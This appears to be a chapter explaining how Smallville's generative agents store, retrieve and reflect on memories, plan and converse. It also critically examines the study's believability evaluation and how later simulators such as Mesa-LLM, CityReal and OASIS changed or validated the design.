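Unlike SimReddit's members, the residents of Smallville carry memories from one encounter to the next. Each has a memory stream, and the town's software copies parts of it into the prompts for the language model, a version of ChatGPT called gpt-3.5-turbo.

At each time step, the software records what a character perceives, retrieves relevant memories, and uses the language model to determine whether the character should continue with its plan or react. The model writes a new plan once a day and generates general conclusions from recent events two or three times a day. The software adds both to the memory stream. Words like "perceive" and "reflect" name steps in a program, and Park and colleagues explain in a footnote that they describe agents as acting only to make the text readable.

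### Perceiving and storing

Smallville's server keeps track of where each character is, what it is doing and which object it is using. At each step, the server finds every character and object within a fixed visual range of Isabella Rodriguez, who works at the cafe, and sends them to her memory, where they are stored as sentences such as "The refrigerator is empty" and "Isabella Rodriguez is setting out the pastries". Each entry has a description, the time it was created and the time the software last retrieved it.

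Each character starts with some memories. The designers described each character in a paragraph of phrases separated by semicolons, and the software turns each phrase into a memory. John Lin, who runs the pharmacy, therefore begins the game knowing that he loves his family and that his neighbour Sam Moore is a kind man.

The software doesn't filter out trivia at this stage, so only retrieval separates what matters from what doesn't. Park's course slides, *Architecting Generative Agents* (2024), show part of Isabella's stream in which "Giorgio is playing the piano" appears three times with the same timestamp.

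### The retrieval rule

Park and colleagues found that characters gave uninformative answers when prompted with a summary of all their experiences instead of selected memories. When they asked a character named Isabella what she was passionate about, the summary version of her talked about collaborating on events and keeping a cafe clean and organized. With selected memories, she talked about making people feel welcome and planning events such as a Valentine's Day party.

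To select memories, the software gives every entry in the stream a score:

score = α₁ × recency + α₂ × importance + α₃ × relevance

The three weights (the α's) are all 1 in Smallville.

Recency is 0.995ʰ, where h is the number of game hours since the software last retrieved the memory. Each retrieval resets h to zero, so recency stays high for memories the software retrieves often.

When the software stores a memory, it prompts the language model to rate the memory's importance, or poignancy, from 1 for "purely mundane" events like brushing one's teeth to 10 for events like a break-up or a college acceptance. The model gave 2 to cleaning up a room and 8 to asking a crush out on a date. The model rates each memory only once, so if a chance meeting in the park later turns into a friendship, the record of the meeting keeps its original low score.

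Relevance depends on a query, which is a piece of text about the current situation. A language model converts the query and each memory into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions, and the software measures this with cosine similarity:

cosine similarity = (a · b) ÷ (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two embeddings. The result is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

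These three quantities are on different scales, so before adding them the software rescales each one to run from 0 to 1 across the memories it is comparing:

scaled value = (value − lowest) ÷ (highest − lowest)

This is called min-max scaling. The memories with the highest totals go into the prompt, as many as fit.

### A worked example

Suppose a customer asks Isabella, who has only three memories, what she is looking forward to at the cafe. The numbers in this example are invented. In each cell, the scaled value follows the arrow.

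| Memory | Recency | Importance | Relevance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isabella is setting out the pastries | 1 hour: 0.995 → 1 | 2 → 0 | 0.40 → 0.20 | 1.20 |
| Isabella and Maria are planning a party at the cafe | 24 hours: 0.887 → 0.39 | 7 → 0.83 | 0.80 → 1 | 2.22 |
| Isabella's oldest friend is leaving town | 40 hours: 0.818 → 0 | 8 → 1 | 0.30 → 0 | 1.00 |

The memory of the party ranks first by a wide margin, as it should. If the prompt has room for one more memory, it includes the pastries, which rank above the friend's departure.

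Scaling causes that second result. Before scaling, the pastries lead the friend by only 0.18 on recency. If the software had added raw recency to the other two scaled scores, the friend would have scored 1.82 and the pastries 1.20.

The effect is general, because a decay of 0.995 per hour is very slow. Recency halves only after

ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.995 ≈ 138 game hours,

or almost six days, and Smallville ran for two. A memory that nobody had retrieved since the start would still have a recency of 0.79 at the end. On its own, such a slow decay would make age nearly irrelevant. Min-max scaling stretches the narrow range from 0.79 to 1 across the whole range from 0 to 1, so the oldest memory gets nothing, a memory from 24 hours ago gets 0.47 and one from a moment ago gets the full point.

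The exact decay rate hardly matters over so short a time. With 0.99 instead of 0.995, the day-old memory would score 0.44. The length of the run matters much more, since after two weeks, with at least one memory untouched since the start, a day-old memory would score 0.86. A day-old memory therefore counts as fairly old in a short simulation but recent in a long one, which isn't obvious from the formula.

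Park and colleagues say their retrieval rule is one of many possible and suggest tuning its three parts. Even a well-tuned version would score each memory separately, so it can retrieve one part of a story without the rest. When the researchers asked a character called Tom about the Valentine's party, he wasn't sure there was one, but he remembered that he had to discuss the election with Isabella at the party. The software had retrieved the record of his plan but not the record of the party.

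### Reflection

Park and colleagues asked Klaus Mueller, the student, which of the people he knew he would spend an hour with. With only observations to draw on, he picked Wolfgang, his dorm neighbour, because Wolfgang appeared most often in his memories. This was a poor choice, because the two only ever saw each other in passing.

Reflection adds broader statements to the stream. The software keeps a running total of the importance of recent events and starts a round of reflection when the total passes 150. If events scored 3 on average, reflection would start after about 50 of them, or sooner if they scored higher.

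The software first shows the model the 100 most recent records and prompts it for the three most salient high-level questions that can be answered from them. For Klaus, these include what topic he is passionate about and what his relationship is with Maria Lopez, a fellow student. Each question is used as a query for the retrieval rule, which can also return records older than those 100. Finally, the model receives the retrieved memories as a numbered list and writes five insights, citing by number the memories that support each one. One insight is that Klaus is dedicated to his research on gentrification, "because of 1, 2, 8, 15".

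The software stores the insights as new memories, with pointers to the records they cite. Once Klaus has one reflection about his passion for research and another about Maria's work on her research, the model can connect them. When asked again who he would spend the hour with, he chooses Maria.

Since reflections are memories, the model can use them as evidence for further reflections. Observations and reflections form a tree, with observations at the bottom and increasingly abstract statements above them. For example, Klaus reads about gentrification, talks to a librarian about his project, and comes to see himself as highly dedicated. A researcher can trace that view back to its sources by following the pointers to the records the model cited, but someone still has to check that those records support the conclusion. A mistaken reflection low in the tree can become evidence for others.

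It is less clear how often these conclusions reach a later prompt. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of the safety risks of giving agents memory, rates several memory designs on scales from 0 to 1. It gives the generative-agents design only 0.15 for summarization, because the retrieval logs contain mostly word-for-word observations and fewer reflections. This may be partly because observations outnumber reflections in the memory stream. The software adds a handful of insights each time it reflects, but between reflections it adds a sentence about every object, including chairs and pianos.

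### Planning a day

Plans stop Klaus from eating lunch three times. To get a plan, the software gives the model a character's name, age, traits, a short description and a summary of the previous day. The prompt for Eddy Lin, John's son and a music student, ends with the date, the words "Here is Eddy's plan today in broad strokes" and the number 1. The prompt is a document for the model to finish, like SimReddit's prompt for Layla's post, even though this model has had instruction tuning.

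The model divides Eddy's day into five to eight parts, including work on his new composition from 1:00 to 5:00 pm. The software stores this outline and prompts the model to break it into hours, and then into pieces of 5 to 15 minutes. In the hourly version, Eddy brainstorms at 1:00 and takes a break at 4:00. The detailed version splits the break into a snack at 4:00, a walk around his workspace at 4:05 and some tidying up at 4:50. Park and colleagues point out that without this detail, a painter might sit painting in one spot for four hours and never mix a colour.

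The model fills in the details only shortly before Eddy needs them, because something will probably interrupt him and make a detailed plan for the evening useless. Each entry in the plan specifies a place, a starting time and a duration. Plans are also stored in the memory stream, so a character can retrieve its intentions along with what it has seen and concluded.

The short description of Eddy in this prompt also comes from his memories. At regular intervals the software runs three searches, on his core characteristics, his current occupation and his feelings about his recent progress in life. The model summarizes the results, and the software adds his name, age and traits, then reuses the text in many later prompts. New memories can displace the designers' original biography in these searches, so Park and colleagues expect a character's summary and behaviour to evolve.

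### Reacting and speaking

At each time step, the model can change the plan. Most observations don't require a change. For example, a painter who notices an easel can keep painting.

Suppose John comes home early and sees Eddy walking in the garden. The software searches John's memories for his relationship with Eddy and for anything connected with what Eddy is doing. It summarizes the results, including that Eddy likes to walk when he is thinking about music. It then gives the model a prompt containing John's description, the time, the observation and this summary, followed by the question of whether John should react and how. The model suggests that he could ask Eddy about the composition. The software rewrites John's plan from that minute on and, because the reaction involves another person, starts a conversation.

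The model writes a conversation one line at a time. The prompt for John's opening line contains what John remembers about Eddy and what he intends to ask. The prompt for Eddy's answer contains what Eddy remembers about John, plus the dialogue so far. This continues until one of them ends the conversation. Because each prompt draws on only one character's memories, Isabella can know about a party that her customer hasn't heard of, and he learns something new when she tells him. Park and colleagues mention writing the whole conversation with a single prompt as a way to save effort. That prompt would presumably have to include both characters' memories, which would make it harder to keep what one of them knows out of the other's lines.

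People can take part in the same way. A user can pose as a news reporter and ask John about the election, and he answers. John is more likely to obey a user who speaks as his "inner voice". When the user tells him this way to run against Sam, he decides to run and tells his wife and son.

### From words to places

The model produces sentences, which have to be turned into a location on the map before a character can move. The software represents the town as a tree, in which each place contains smaller places and, at the lowest level, objects. For example, a house contains a kitchen, and the kitchen contains a stove. The software gives the model this last fact as the sentence "there is a stove in the kitchen".

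Every character has its own copy of part of this tree. The copy begins with the character's home, workplace and usual shops, and grows as the character explores. It can be out of date, because the software updates its record of a place only when the character is there.

When Eddy plans a short walk, the model chooses where by working down his tree of known places. It first gets a list of the areas he knows, including the family house, a park and a pub, with a note to prefer the current area if the activity is possible there. It picks the house, then the garden, and then a spot in the garden. The figure walks there along a route found by a standard video-game path-finding algorithm. When a character uses an object, the model also decides how the object changes. Making an espresso, for example, changes the coffee machine from "off" to "brewing coffee". A user can also change an object's state.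 If someone sets Isabella's stove to "burning" while she is making breakfast, she turns it off and starts again.

Names in the tree can mislead the characters. The college dorm in Smallville has a bathroom for one person, but some characters walked in while it was occupied because real dorm bathrooms usually hold several people. Park and colleagues suggest calling it a "one-person bathroom".

### What the model does and what ordinary code does

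The table separates the work of the language model from that of conventional software.

| Step | Language model | Ordinary code |
|---|---|---|
| Perceive and store | Rates importance, produces the embedding | Finds what is in range, adds the time, saves the entry |
| Retrieve | Produces an embedding of the query | Computes, scales and adds the scores, picks the highest |
| Reflect | Writes the questions and insights | Watches for the total of 150, supplies the records, saves the pointers |
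| Plan | Writes the outline and the details | Saves the plan, asks for detail as the time approaches |
| React and speak | Decides whether to react, writes each line | Builds the prompts, passes lines between speakers |
| Move and act | Chooses the place and the object's new state | Finds the path, moves the figure, updates the object |

The code does not interpret the sentences, but it determines which ones the model receives. It is also easier to test than the model's part. Stanford University's *Assignment 1*, from Park's course, has students write the three parts of the retrieval score. The function for importance only looks up a number that the model assigned earlier. Students test their code on Matthew Jacobs, a fictional Texan in the property business, and get full marks for retrieval if at least 80 per cent of the memories match a reference list. Graders have no such list for Matthew's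 answers, so they judge how closely the answers align with his memories.

With all these calls to a model, simulating two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars and took several days. *Remembering More, Risking More* gives the design 0.9 out of 1 for processing overhead, because saving a memory can involve an embedding, an importance rating and a round of reflection.

### What later designs kept and changed

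Park and colleagues expected memory, planning and reflection to remain the basic parts of generative agents as models improved, and so far they have been right. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025), a review of social simulation with language models, lists the same three parts as typical, along with communication. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, still teaches Park and colleagues' 2023 framework. It has students run the same scenario twice, once with a standard memory and once with a memory biased towards negative events, and compare how the characters behave. The book warns that a subtle change in how memories are weighted, or a single word in a personality description, can fundamentally alter what a character does.

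If so, the numbers in the retrieval rule are worth examining, and later developers have chosen quite different ones. *YuLan-OneSim* (2025), a general-purpose social simulator, lets users define the scores it uses to rank memories, such as recency, importance and relevance. It also adds ways to merge and forget memories and offers a choice of planning methods, one of which has the model reason about what other people are thinking.

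The open-source library Mesa-LLM keeps the design's name but changes much of how it works. According to Mesa-LLM's *Source code for mesa_llm.memory.episodic_memory*, it uses the same decay of 0.995 and min-max scaling as the 2023 paper. But it applies the decay per simulation step, whatever length of time a step represents, and counts from when a memory was created, so retrieving a memory no longer keeps it fresh. The model rates an entry's importance from 1 to 5 by how much it helps with a task, rather than by how poignant it is. Once the store holds 200 entries, each new one replaces the oldest, however important the oldest is.

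Mesa-LLM also has no relevance score yet. It ranks memories only by recency and importance, so it selects the same 30 whether someone asks Isabella about the party or about her rent. In the example above, the party would still come first, but only by 1.22 to 1.00, and the other two memories would tie. Someone who uses this version and reports results for "generative agents" is testing much simpler agents than those in Smallville.

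*GATSim* (2025), which simulates travel in a city, drops the separate tree of places for each character and stores places and times with other long-term memories. It searches these memories by keyword, by meaning, and by place and time. This suits a simulation of commuters, because where and when something happened is often what matters most to them.

Reflection has changed more. In Smallville, it adds insights to the memory stream without removing anything, so the stream keeps growing. *Forgetful but Faithful* (2025) criticizes reflection in general for this, and argues that longer context windows don't settle what an agent should keep or for how long. That question matters more when the memories concern real people, who may want an agent to be discreet.

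*CityReal* (2026), another city simulator, limits how often characters reflect and how many reflections they keep. Characters reflect once, at the end of each simulated day, using a summary of the day, up to 24 memories from it and the eight most relevant existing reflections. The model can propose up to four new reflections, each of which must include a tendency, the context in which it applies, the evidence for it and what it implies for future behaviour. The software merges any proposal that agrees with an existing reflection. It adds at most three new entries a day, doesn't create separate entries for proposals with little evidence, and caps the total at 100. A character who has lunch at the same cafe every day should therefore end up with one well-supported reflection about it, whereas Smallville's method could produce a dozen.

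*MemoryForge* (2026) gives characters more of a past by having a model write a lifetime of memories for a persona before any role-play starts, including milestones and the historical, cultural and social setting. Changing the model that writes the memories made little difference to how human-like the character seemed, which its developers take as evidence that the method matters more than the model. They tested this on a subset of PersonaGym, a role-playing benchmark, so it is unclear whether such a character would also stay convincing over several days in a simulated town.

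### Whether long context windows replace retrieval

The 2024 agents based on real people don't use retrieval, because each person's whole interview fits in the prompt. With today's longer context windows, a developer could reasonably ask why a simulated townsperson's whole memory shouldn't go in the prompt too.

*InterviewSim* (2026), which simulates personalities from their interviews, varied how many past answers the model received and how the software chose them. Increasing the number of relevant examples from 10 to 100 raised the score for similarity in content only from 3.46 to 3.52. With 100 randomly chosen examples, the score was 3.38, lower than with 10 relevant ones, and the answers contradicted the record slightly more often. These differences are small, but they suggest that extra text helps little unless it is relevant to the question.

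*HEART-Bench* (2026) tested which memories a model needs to get a character's decisions right. For each of 176 decisions by 11 characters, models received 30 memories and no description of the character's personality or values. The memories were the character's own and relevant to the decision, the character's own but retrieved for a different situation, another character's for the same situation, or a random selection of the character's own. Models were consistently more accurate with the character's own relevant memories. This is good support for the basic idea behind the 2023 rule, which is to search a character's own stream for memories that fit the moment. The comparison didn't test recency or importance.

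*Towards Real-world Human Behavior Simulation* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected three months of activity by 200 real users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform, and had models predict what each user would do next. Increasing the history given to the models from 32,000 tokens to as many as 128,000 did not reliably improve their predictions. The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, has since had several successors, so newer models may make better use of long histories.

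The same data also raise a problem for favouring recent memories. Chen and colleagues traced the events leading to 180 purchases and similar decisions, and more than 60 per cent depended on something from over three days earlier. In one case, a user searched for the brand Xiaomi and bought one of its products 12 days later, after watching related videos and a live stream. A model identified these chains of events and people checked them, so they are plausible histories, not proven causes. Still, a rule that favours recent memories will tend to miss the first search unless that search scores highly for relevance. The 2025 review also notes that similarity in meaning doesn't capture whether one event caused another or whether somebody made a promise.

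### When memory and plans are not enough

*Classic AI as Scaffolding for LLM Social Agents* (Gershman, 2026) makes a more basic criticism, about promises and obligations. It describes simulated business partners who meet for lunch and discuss their deal indefinitely without ordering, eating, paying or leaving. The lunch as a whole is implausible, even though each line of dialogue is plausible. In a simulated hotel, a guest and clerk talk through the options, but the clerk never hands over a key.

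Smallville has little protection against this. Each plan there belongs to one character, and the software doesn't represent a lunch as a shared event with required steps. Gershman's system, EpisodeSim, adds a record of those steps. Before a scene begins, a controller called the World Master uses the language model to work out from a short premise what this kind of encounter normally involves. It then tracks what has happened and what remains. Once the waiter brings the bill, the scene can't end normally until somebody pays. If a character tries to send a signed contract that doesn't exist yet, the World Master can change the action to sending a draft for review.

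The idea comes from the 1970s, when Roger Schank and Robert Abelson described everyday events such as restaurant meals as "scripts" with roles, props and expected steps. Researchers had to write those scripts by hand, much as Loyall's group wrote Wolf's behaviour. In EpisodeSim, a model writes a script in ordinary text for each new scene.

Gershman tested whether the scripts help by comparing the full system with a version that had no scripts or rules for ending a scene, but kept memories, goals, plans and checks on what is physically possible. This reduced version is fairly close to a generative agent. He concludes that memory and planning can keep a conversation fluent even as the event around it becomes incoherent. The evidence so far is a small qualitative comparison in two settings, a business lunch and a late hotel check-in, and he presents it as a pilot.

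## What the Smallville experiments measured

Park and colleagues interviewed their characters to test whether they were believable as individuals. They also left all 25 to interact for two days of game time and measured how they behaved as a group. The interviews give fairly clear evidence that memory makes the characters more believable. The two-day run, which produced the Valentine's Day party, is harder to interpret.

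### Interviewing the characters

The researchers wrote five questions in each of five categories. Three categories covered the character's description of itself ("Give an introduction of yourself"), its memories ("Who is running for mayor?") and its plans ("What will you be doing at 10 am tomorrow?"). The other two covered its reactions to events, such as a burning breakfast, and its reflections, such as which recent acquaintance it would choose to spend time with and why.

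Four versions of each character answered. The full version could use its whole memory stream. The other three were ablations, versions with parts of the system removed to test what those parts contributed. One had no access to reflections, another had no access to reflections or plans, and the last had no access to reflections, plans, or observations, so it could use nothing from the stream. Park and colleagues consider this last version equivalent to earlier agents built on language models.

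For a human comparison, the researchers also recruited a different crowdworker for each of the 25 characters. The worker watched a replay of the character's life, inspected its memory stream and wrote answers in its voice.

Then 100 evaluators, recruited online, each watched a replay of one character's life and could look up anything in its memory stream. Each evaluator saw one question from every category, with an answer from each of the five conditions, and ranked the answers from most to least believable. The task took about 30 minutes, which isn't long enough to check many answers against two days of records.

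### What a TrueSkill rating means

Park and colleagues converted the rankings into ratings with TrueSkill, a system that Microsoft Research developed to match players on Xbox Live. They treated the five conditions as players and each evaluator's ranking as the result of one match. A condition's rating rises when it finishes above the others, and rises more if the result is surprising.

| Condition | Rating (μ) | Uncertainty (σ) | Chance that the full version ranks higher |
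|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 29.89 | 0.72 | – |
| No reflections | 26.88 | 0.69 | 69% |
| No reflections or plans | 25.64 | 0.68 | 76% |
| Crowdworkers | 22.95 | 0.69 | 88% |
| No reflections, plans or observations | 21.21 | 0.70 | 93% |

The last column is not in the paper. It comes from a formula in the documentation of the Python package TrueSkill:

chance of winning = Φ((μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ √(2β² + σ₁² + σ₂²))

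Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and β is how much a player's performance varies from match to match. The percentages assume the package's default β of about 4.17. Park and colleagues don't state their settings, but the defaults are a reasonable guess because the five ratings average 25.3, close to the default starting value of 25.

These ratings only compare the conditions with each other, so one of the five would have come first even if all of them had produced poor answers. The full version's rating of 29.89 shows that evaluators usually preferred it to the alternatives, but doesn't measure how believable it was.

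Removing observations lowered the score the most, by 4.43 points, and removing reflections lowered it by 3.01. Removing plans lowered it by only 1.24, although the paper's abstract describes all three components as critical. The interview may be a poor test of planning. Plans keep Klaus from eating lunch three times in an afternoon, but an evaluator wouldn't notice repeated lunches from his answer to a single question. The researchers also never tested a version with reflections but no plans, so the experiment can't show what planning contributes when reflection is available.

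Park and colleagues report that every pair of conditions differed significantly (p < 0.001) except the crowdworkers and the version with no memory. Those two are 1.74 TrueSkill points apart, yet the smaller gap for planning was highly significant. This may not be an error, since the tests used the raw ranks, which need not agree exactly with TrueSkill ratings, but it is another reason to be cautious about the result for planning.

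### The effect size of 8.16

The paper also reports that the full version beat the version with no memory by "eight standard deviations", or d = 8.16. Cohen's d is a common measure of how far apart two groups are:

d = (μ₁ − μ₂) ÷ √((σ₁² + σ₂²) ÷ 2)

The printed ratings give (29.89 − 21.21) ÷ 0.71 = 12.2 for this comparison, not the reported 8.16. Comparing the version without reflections to the version with no memory does give 8.16 (5.67 ÷ 0.695), which suggests that Park and colleagues reported the figure for the wrong pair.

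Correcting the number would leave a larger problem, which is that TrueSkill and Cohen's d use different kinds of standard deviation. Cohen's d divides by the spread among individuals. If two groups of people differed in height by eight of these standard deviations, the shortest person in the taller group would almost certainly be taller than everyone in the other. TrueSkill's σ is the system's uncertainty about a rating, which usually shrinks as more matches are played, according to Microsoft Research. Recruiting more evaluators with exactly the same opinions would therefore tend to increase this d.

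The variation in performance, β, is a more suitable basis for an effect size. With β at its default value, the full version leads the version with no memory by about 2.1 standard deviations. That difference is still large, but some evaluators could prefer the weaker version, as the 93 per cent in the table also implies.

### What the interviews leave open

Some of the questions almost guaranteed that characters with access to their memories would do better, since a character without them can't know who is running for mayor in a fictional town. One character, Abigail Chen, denied knowing her acquaintance Rajiv Patel when she had no observations to draw on, and described him enthusiastically when she did. The comparison does show that the software can find and use a relevant record, which is an achievement.

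The value of reflection was less predictable. Without it, Maria Lopez said she didn't know what Wolfgang would like for his birthday, despite their many interactions. With reflection, she had conclusions drawn from the same observations, and she suggested books or software for mathematical music composition.

All the ablated versions drew on memories that the full version had formed. If Park and colleagues had run the town separately for each version, the characters would have had different experiences, and their answers would have been hard to compare. They think their method probably understates the benefit of the full design, since a character without plans or reflections would not have had the same experiences over the two days. This is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, because it measured what each kind of memory adds when a character answers a question, not whether a town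 without reflection would have gone wrong.

The result also does not mean that the characters were more believable than people in general, because the crowdworkers were not professional writers or actors. The researchers describe them as a check on basic competence, not a measure of the best a human could do. For quality control, the first author read each worker's answer to one question to make sure that it was coherent and in character. Four sets of answers failed, and other workers wrote replacements.

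### Two days in the town

Park and colleagues tracked two pieces of news over the two-day run, each known to only one character at the start. Isabella Rodriguez was planning a Valentine's Day party, and Sam Moore was running for mayor. At the end, the researchers asked every character about both. Thirteen of the 25 knew about the party, and eight knew about Sam's candidacy. The researchers checked the memory stream of every character who claimed to know and found the conversation where it had heard the news.

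They also asked each character whether it knew each of the others, and counted a pair as having a relationship if both said yes. The share of pairs with a relationship, called the network density, rose from 0.167 to 0.74, or from about 50 to 222 of the 300 possible pairs among 25 characters. Six of 453 answers about knowing someone had no basis in the character's memories.

A density of 0.74 means the average character had about 18 acquaintances, up from about 4 two days earlier. Knowing of someone was enough to count, so these weren't necessarily friends. The increase still reflects a lot of socializing, but the study didn't compare it with a real village.

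Some acquaintances did affect later conversations. Sam met Latoya Williams in the park, where she mentioned a photography project, and he asked about it when they met again. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, a 2024 philosophical study, confirms from Sam's initial (seed) memories that he hadn't known her before.

Isabella spent the day before the party inviting people and decorating the cafe. Twelve characters heard about the party from her or from others, and five came. Park and colleagues interviewed the seven who didn't. Three had other commitments, such as Rajiv, a painter who was busy with an upcoming show. The other four said they were interested but had made no plan to attend.

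### How much of the party was emergent

Park and colleagues call the party emergent, with some justification, because they didn't program it. Nobody wrote a rule for Isabella to ask Maria for help with the decorations or decided in advance which characters would come. The party could also have failed in many ways, for example if Isabella had forgotten to invite anyone or the guests had gone to the wrong place.

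However, the party depended more on the starting conditions than the abstract suggests. In the abstract, the party grows from a single idea, that one character wants to throw it, but according to the body of the paper, the designers also gave Maria a crush on Klaus. She invited him to the party, he accepted, and both came. This is the only date the paper describes, and it might never have happened without the crush. Isabella's plan also specified the place, day and hours, and she worked in a cafe that other characters visited, so she met plenty of potential guests.

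The characters' behavior also drew on knowledge from the language model's training. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, warn that a model may reproduce events and interactions from its training text when researchers want the simulation to generate them. Text about Valentine's Day is full of decorations, invitations and secret crushes. Getting 25 characters to act out a familiar story at the right time and place is still difficult, but an invented festival with unfamiliar customs would better test whether they can develop a social event among themselves.

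The results also come from one run. If Park and colleagues had run the town 20 times, five guests might usually have come, or the party might often have failed. They also didn't repeat the run without reflection or planning, so the results can't show which parts of the software the party depended on.

### Where the characters failed

Some characters failed to retrieve memories they had. Rajiv had heard about Sam's candidacy, but when the researchers asked about the election, he said he hadn't been following it closely. We know this was an error only because his memory stream is available. Many real people would give the same answer, so an evaluator could easily have found it believable.

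Characters also embellished what they knew. Isabella correctly reported that Sam was running, but added that he would make an announcement the next day, though the two had never discussed one. Yuriko Yamamoto said that her neighbour, Adam Smith, had written *Wealth of Nations*. The language model had attributed to him the book by the famous economist of the same name.

Characters also made mistakes in how they used places. Shops in Smallville closed at around five, but a few characters went in afterwards. Many characters had lunch at the cafe at first, but some switched to a nearby bar when they learned about it, though the designers had intended the bar for evenings. The second error is worrying because it came from learning more about the town. A longer run would give characters more places to choose from, and two days is too short to tell how far their behaviour would deteriorate.

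The characters were also too agreeable, which Park and colleagues tentatively attribute to instruction tuning. Other characters suggested that Isabella's party include a Shakespeare reading or a professional networking event. Neither idea fitted her character, but she rarely said no. Over time her interests changed, and when someone asked whether she liked English literature, she said she was very interested in it.

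The memory design may have made this worse. Each suggestion entered Isabella's memory stream, where the software could retrieve it when it next summarized who she was. People also pick up interests from friends, so no single change proves a fault. But if every character adopts whatever the others propose, they will gradually become more alike, which makes them less believable and does even more harm to the simulation of a society.

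Agreeableness also makes the social results harder to interpret. Characters who are always happy to chat spread news easily and are more likely to accept an invitation. The four characters who expressed interest in the party but never planned to go may only have been polite.

### Believability as evidence

Those four absent guests also show the limits of interviews, since what a character says it would like to do may not predict what it does. *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* (2025) examines whether agents' stated beliefs match their behaviour in simulations of trust.

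*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, the 2025 review, warns that fluent and assertive language can lead human evaluators to overestimate the quality of an answer. Fluency can't easily explain the differences between the Smallville ablations, because the same language model wrote all the answers, but assertiveness might explain some of them. Maria's answer about the birthday present was better informed and more confident when she had access to reflection, and the rankings don't show which quality the evaluators rewarded.

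*Simulating Society Requires Simulating Thought* (2025) objects instead that evaluations reward answers that are plausible one at a time and ignore whether an agent contradicts itself elsewhere. The Smallville paper contains a possible example. Tom Moreno tells Isabella that he doesn't like Sam and thinks he is out of touch with the community. In another conversation, he tells John Lin that Sam has been working hard and will get a lot of support. John tells a user posing as a reporter that he, Tom and Yuriko have all agreed to vote for Sam. Each statement is plausible on its own, but the Smallville paper doesn't discuss whether Tom changed his mind or was being tactful, or whether John invented the agreement.

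It is also uncertain whether believable individuals produce a believable group. Park told Stanford HAI that if individual agents are believable, "collectively they should also behave like humans". Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, find that early papers in this field often use evidence that single agents work to support claims about the whole simulation. Believable agents could still form an unrealistic society, such as a town where each polite acceptance seems natural but hardly anyone refuses anything.

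Zhao and colleagues also distinguish producing a phenomenon from explaining it. They borrow an example from the philosopher Carl Craver: two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers, but most people don't multiply that way. Similarly, Smallville shows that news can spread through a town of language-model characters, but not that it spreads for the same reasons as in a real town. The reasons hardly matter in a game, but they matter to someone who wants to know what would happen if the cafe closed, because the answer depends on why people behave as they do.

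Believability has nevertheless remained a popular measure. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 simulations with interacting language-model agents and found that 12 used human or human-like judgement as a main form of validation. *Affordable Generative Agents* (2024) cut costs by having the model generate fewer responses, but kept Smallville's believability test and network measures. *How Far Are LLMs from Believable AI?* (2023) introduced a believability benchmark because its developers knew of no systematic one.

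Some later interview questions are easier to check. *Metacognition is all you need?* (2024) also interviews simulated townspeople at the end of a run and asks, among other things, who they suspect is the murderer. If the scenario has a culprit, a character's answer can be wrong even if it sounds convincing.

A stricter test compares agents with what real people did. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (2025) used records of online shopping and asked models to predict each customer's next action. Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, given only a prompt, predicted correctly 11.69 per cent of the time. That model is now old, and even a good simulation would miss many actions because a shopper often has several reasonable next steps. But a wrong prediction may be as believable as the right one, so an evaluator who saw only the simulated shopper could not tell whether the prediction was correct.

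## Larger simulated societies and how they are validated

The difference between believable agents and a realistic society matters more when researchers use a simulation to judge real platforms or policies. Social scientists have simulated groups since the early 1970s with agent-based models, in which a programmer gives each individual a few simple rules and observes how the group behaves. Critics complained that the rules were too crude to represent people and that modellers rarely checked their results against data. Replacing the rules with a language model at least partly solves the first problem but may make the second worse.

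### What changes with thousands of agents

Twenty-five agents form 300 possible pairs, a thousand form about 500,000, and a million form about 500 billion. Nobody can simulate that many meetings, so a large simulation needs a rule for who encounters whom. Characters in Smallville met by walking into the same cafe, while on a simulated social platform, a follower network and a news feed determine which agents encounter each other.

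The model also has to run far more often. In *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, the journal version of their review, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) calculate the cost of a run with 100,000 model calls, in which 100 agents each have 10 interactions in each of 100 steps. With 100 input tokens and 100 output tokens per call, the run cost $5 with OpenAI's cheapest model in June 2025, or $100 with the more capable GPT-4.1.

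One run isn't enough to test a simulation, though. Testing ten values for each of two settings in every combination, with ten repeats, takes 1,000 runs. That costs $5,000 at $5 per run or $100,000 at $100 per run. Larooij and Törnberg put the higher cost at half a million dollars, but that doesn't match their prices. The $5,000 and $100,000 estimates are low for a simulated news feed, since a prompt with 40 posts would probably need over a thousand tokens.

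The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a trade-off between computing power, running time, the number of agents and how accurately each one behaves. Designers can make fewer model calls by running only some agents at a time, shortening their memories, or having the model make several decisions in one call.

### OASIS and its million users

OASIS (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one of the simulators that did badly on ThreadBench, can simulate up to a million agents and has versions that imitate X and Reddit. Each step covers three minutes of simulated time. Each agent has a probability of being active for each hour of the day, and the software uses these probabilities to decide which agents to activate.

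A recommender then picks posts for each active agent. In the X version, some come from accounts the agent follows and others from strangers with similar interests. The model receives these posts along with the agent's self-description and a record of what the agent has seen and done. The model then chooses from 21 actions, such as reposting, muting someone or doing nothing, and explains the choice. Agents have a memory but no equivalent of Smallville's reflections or daily plans.

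The Reddit version ranks posts by a formula that Reddit has disclosed:

hot score = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) ÷ 45,000

Here u and d are the upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed date in 2005. Going from 10 to 100 net upvotes raises a post's score by one point, and so does posting it 12.5 hours later. Any post with more downvotes than upvotes ranks below every post with more upvotes than downvotes.

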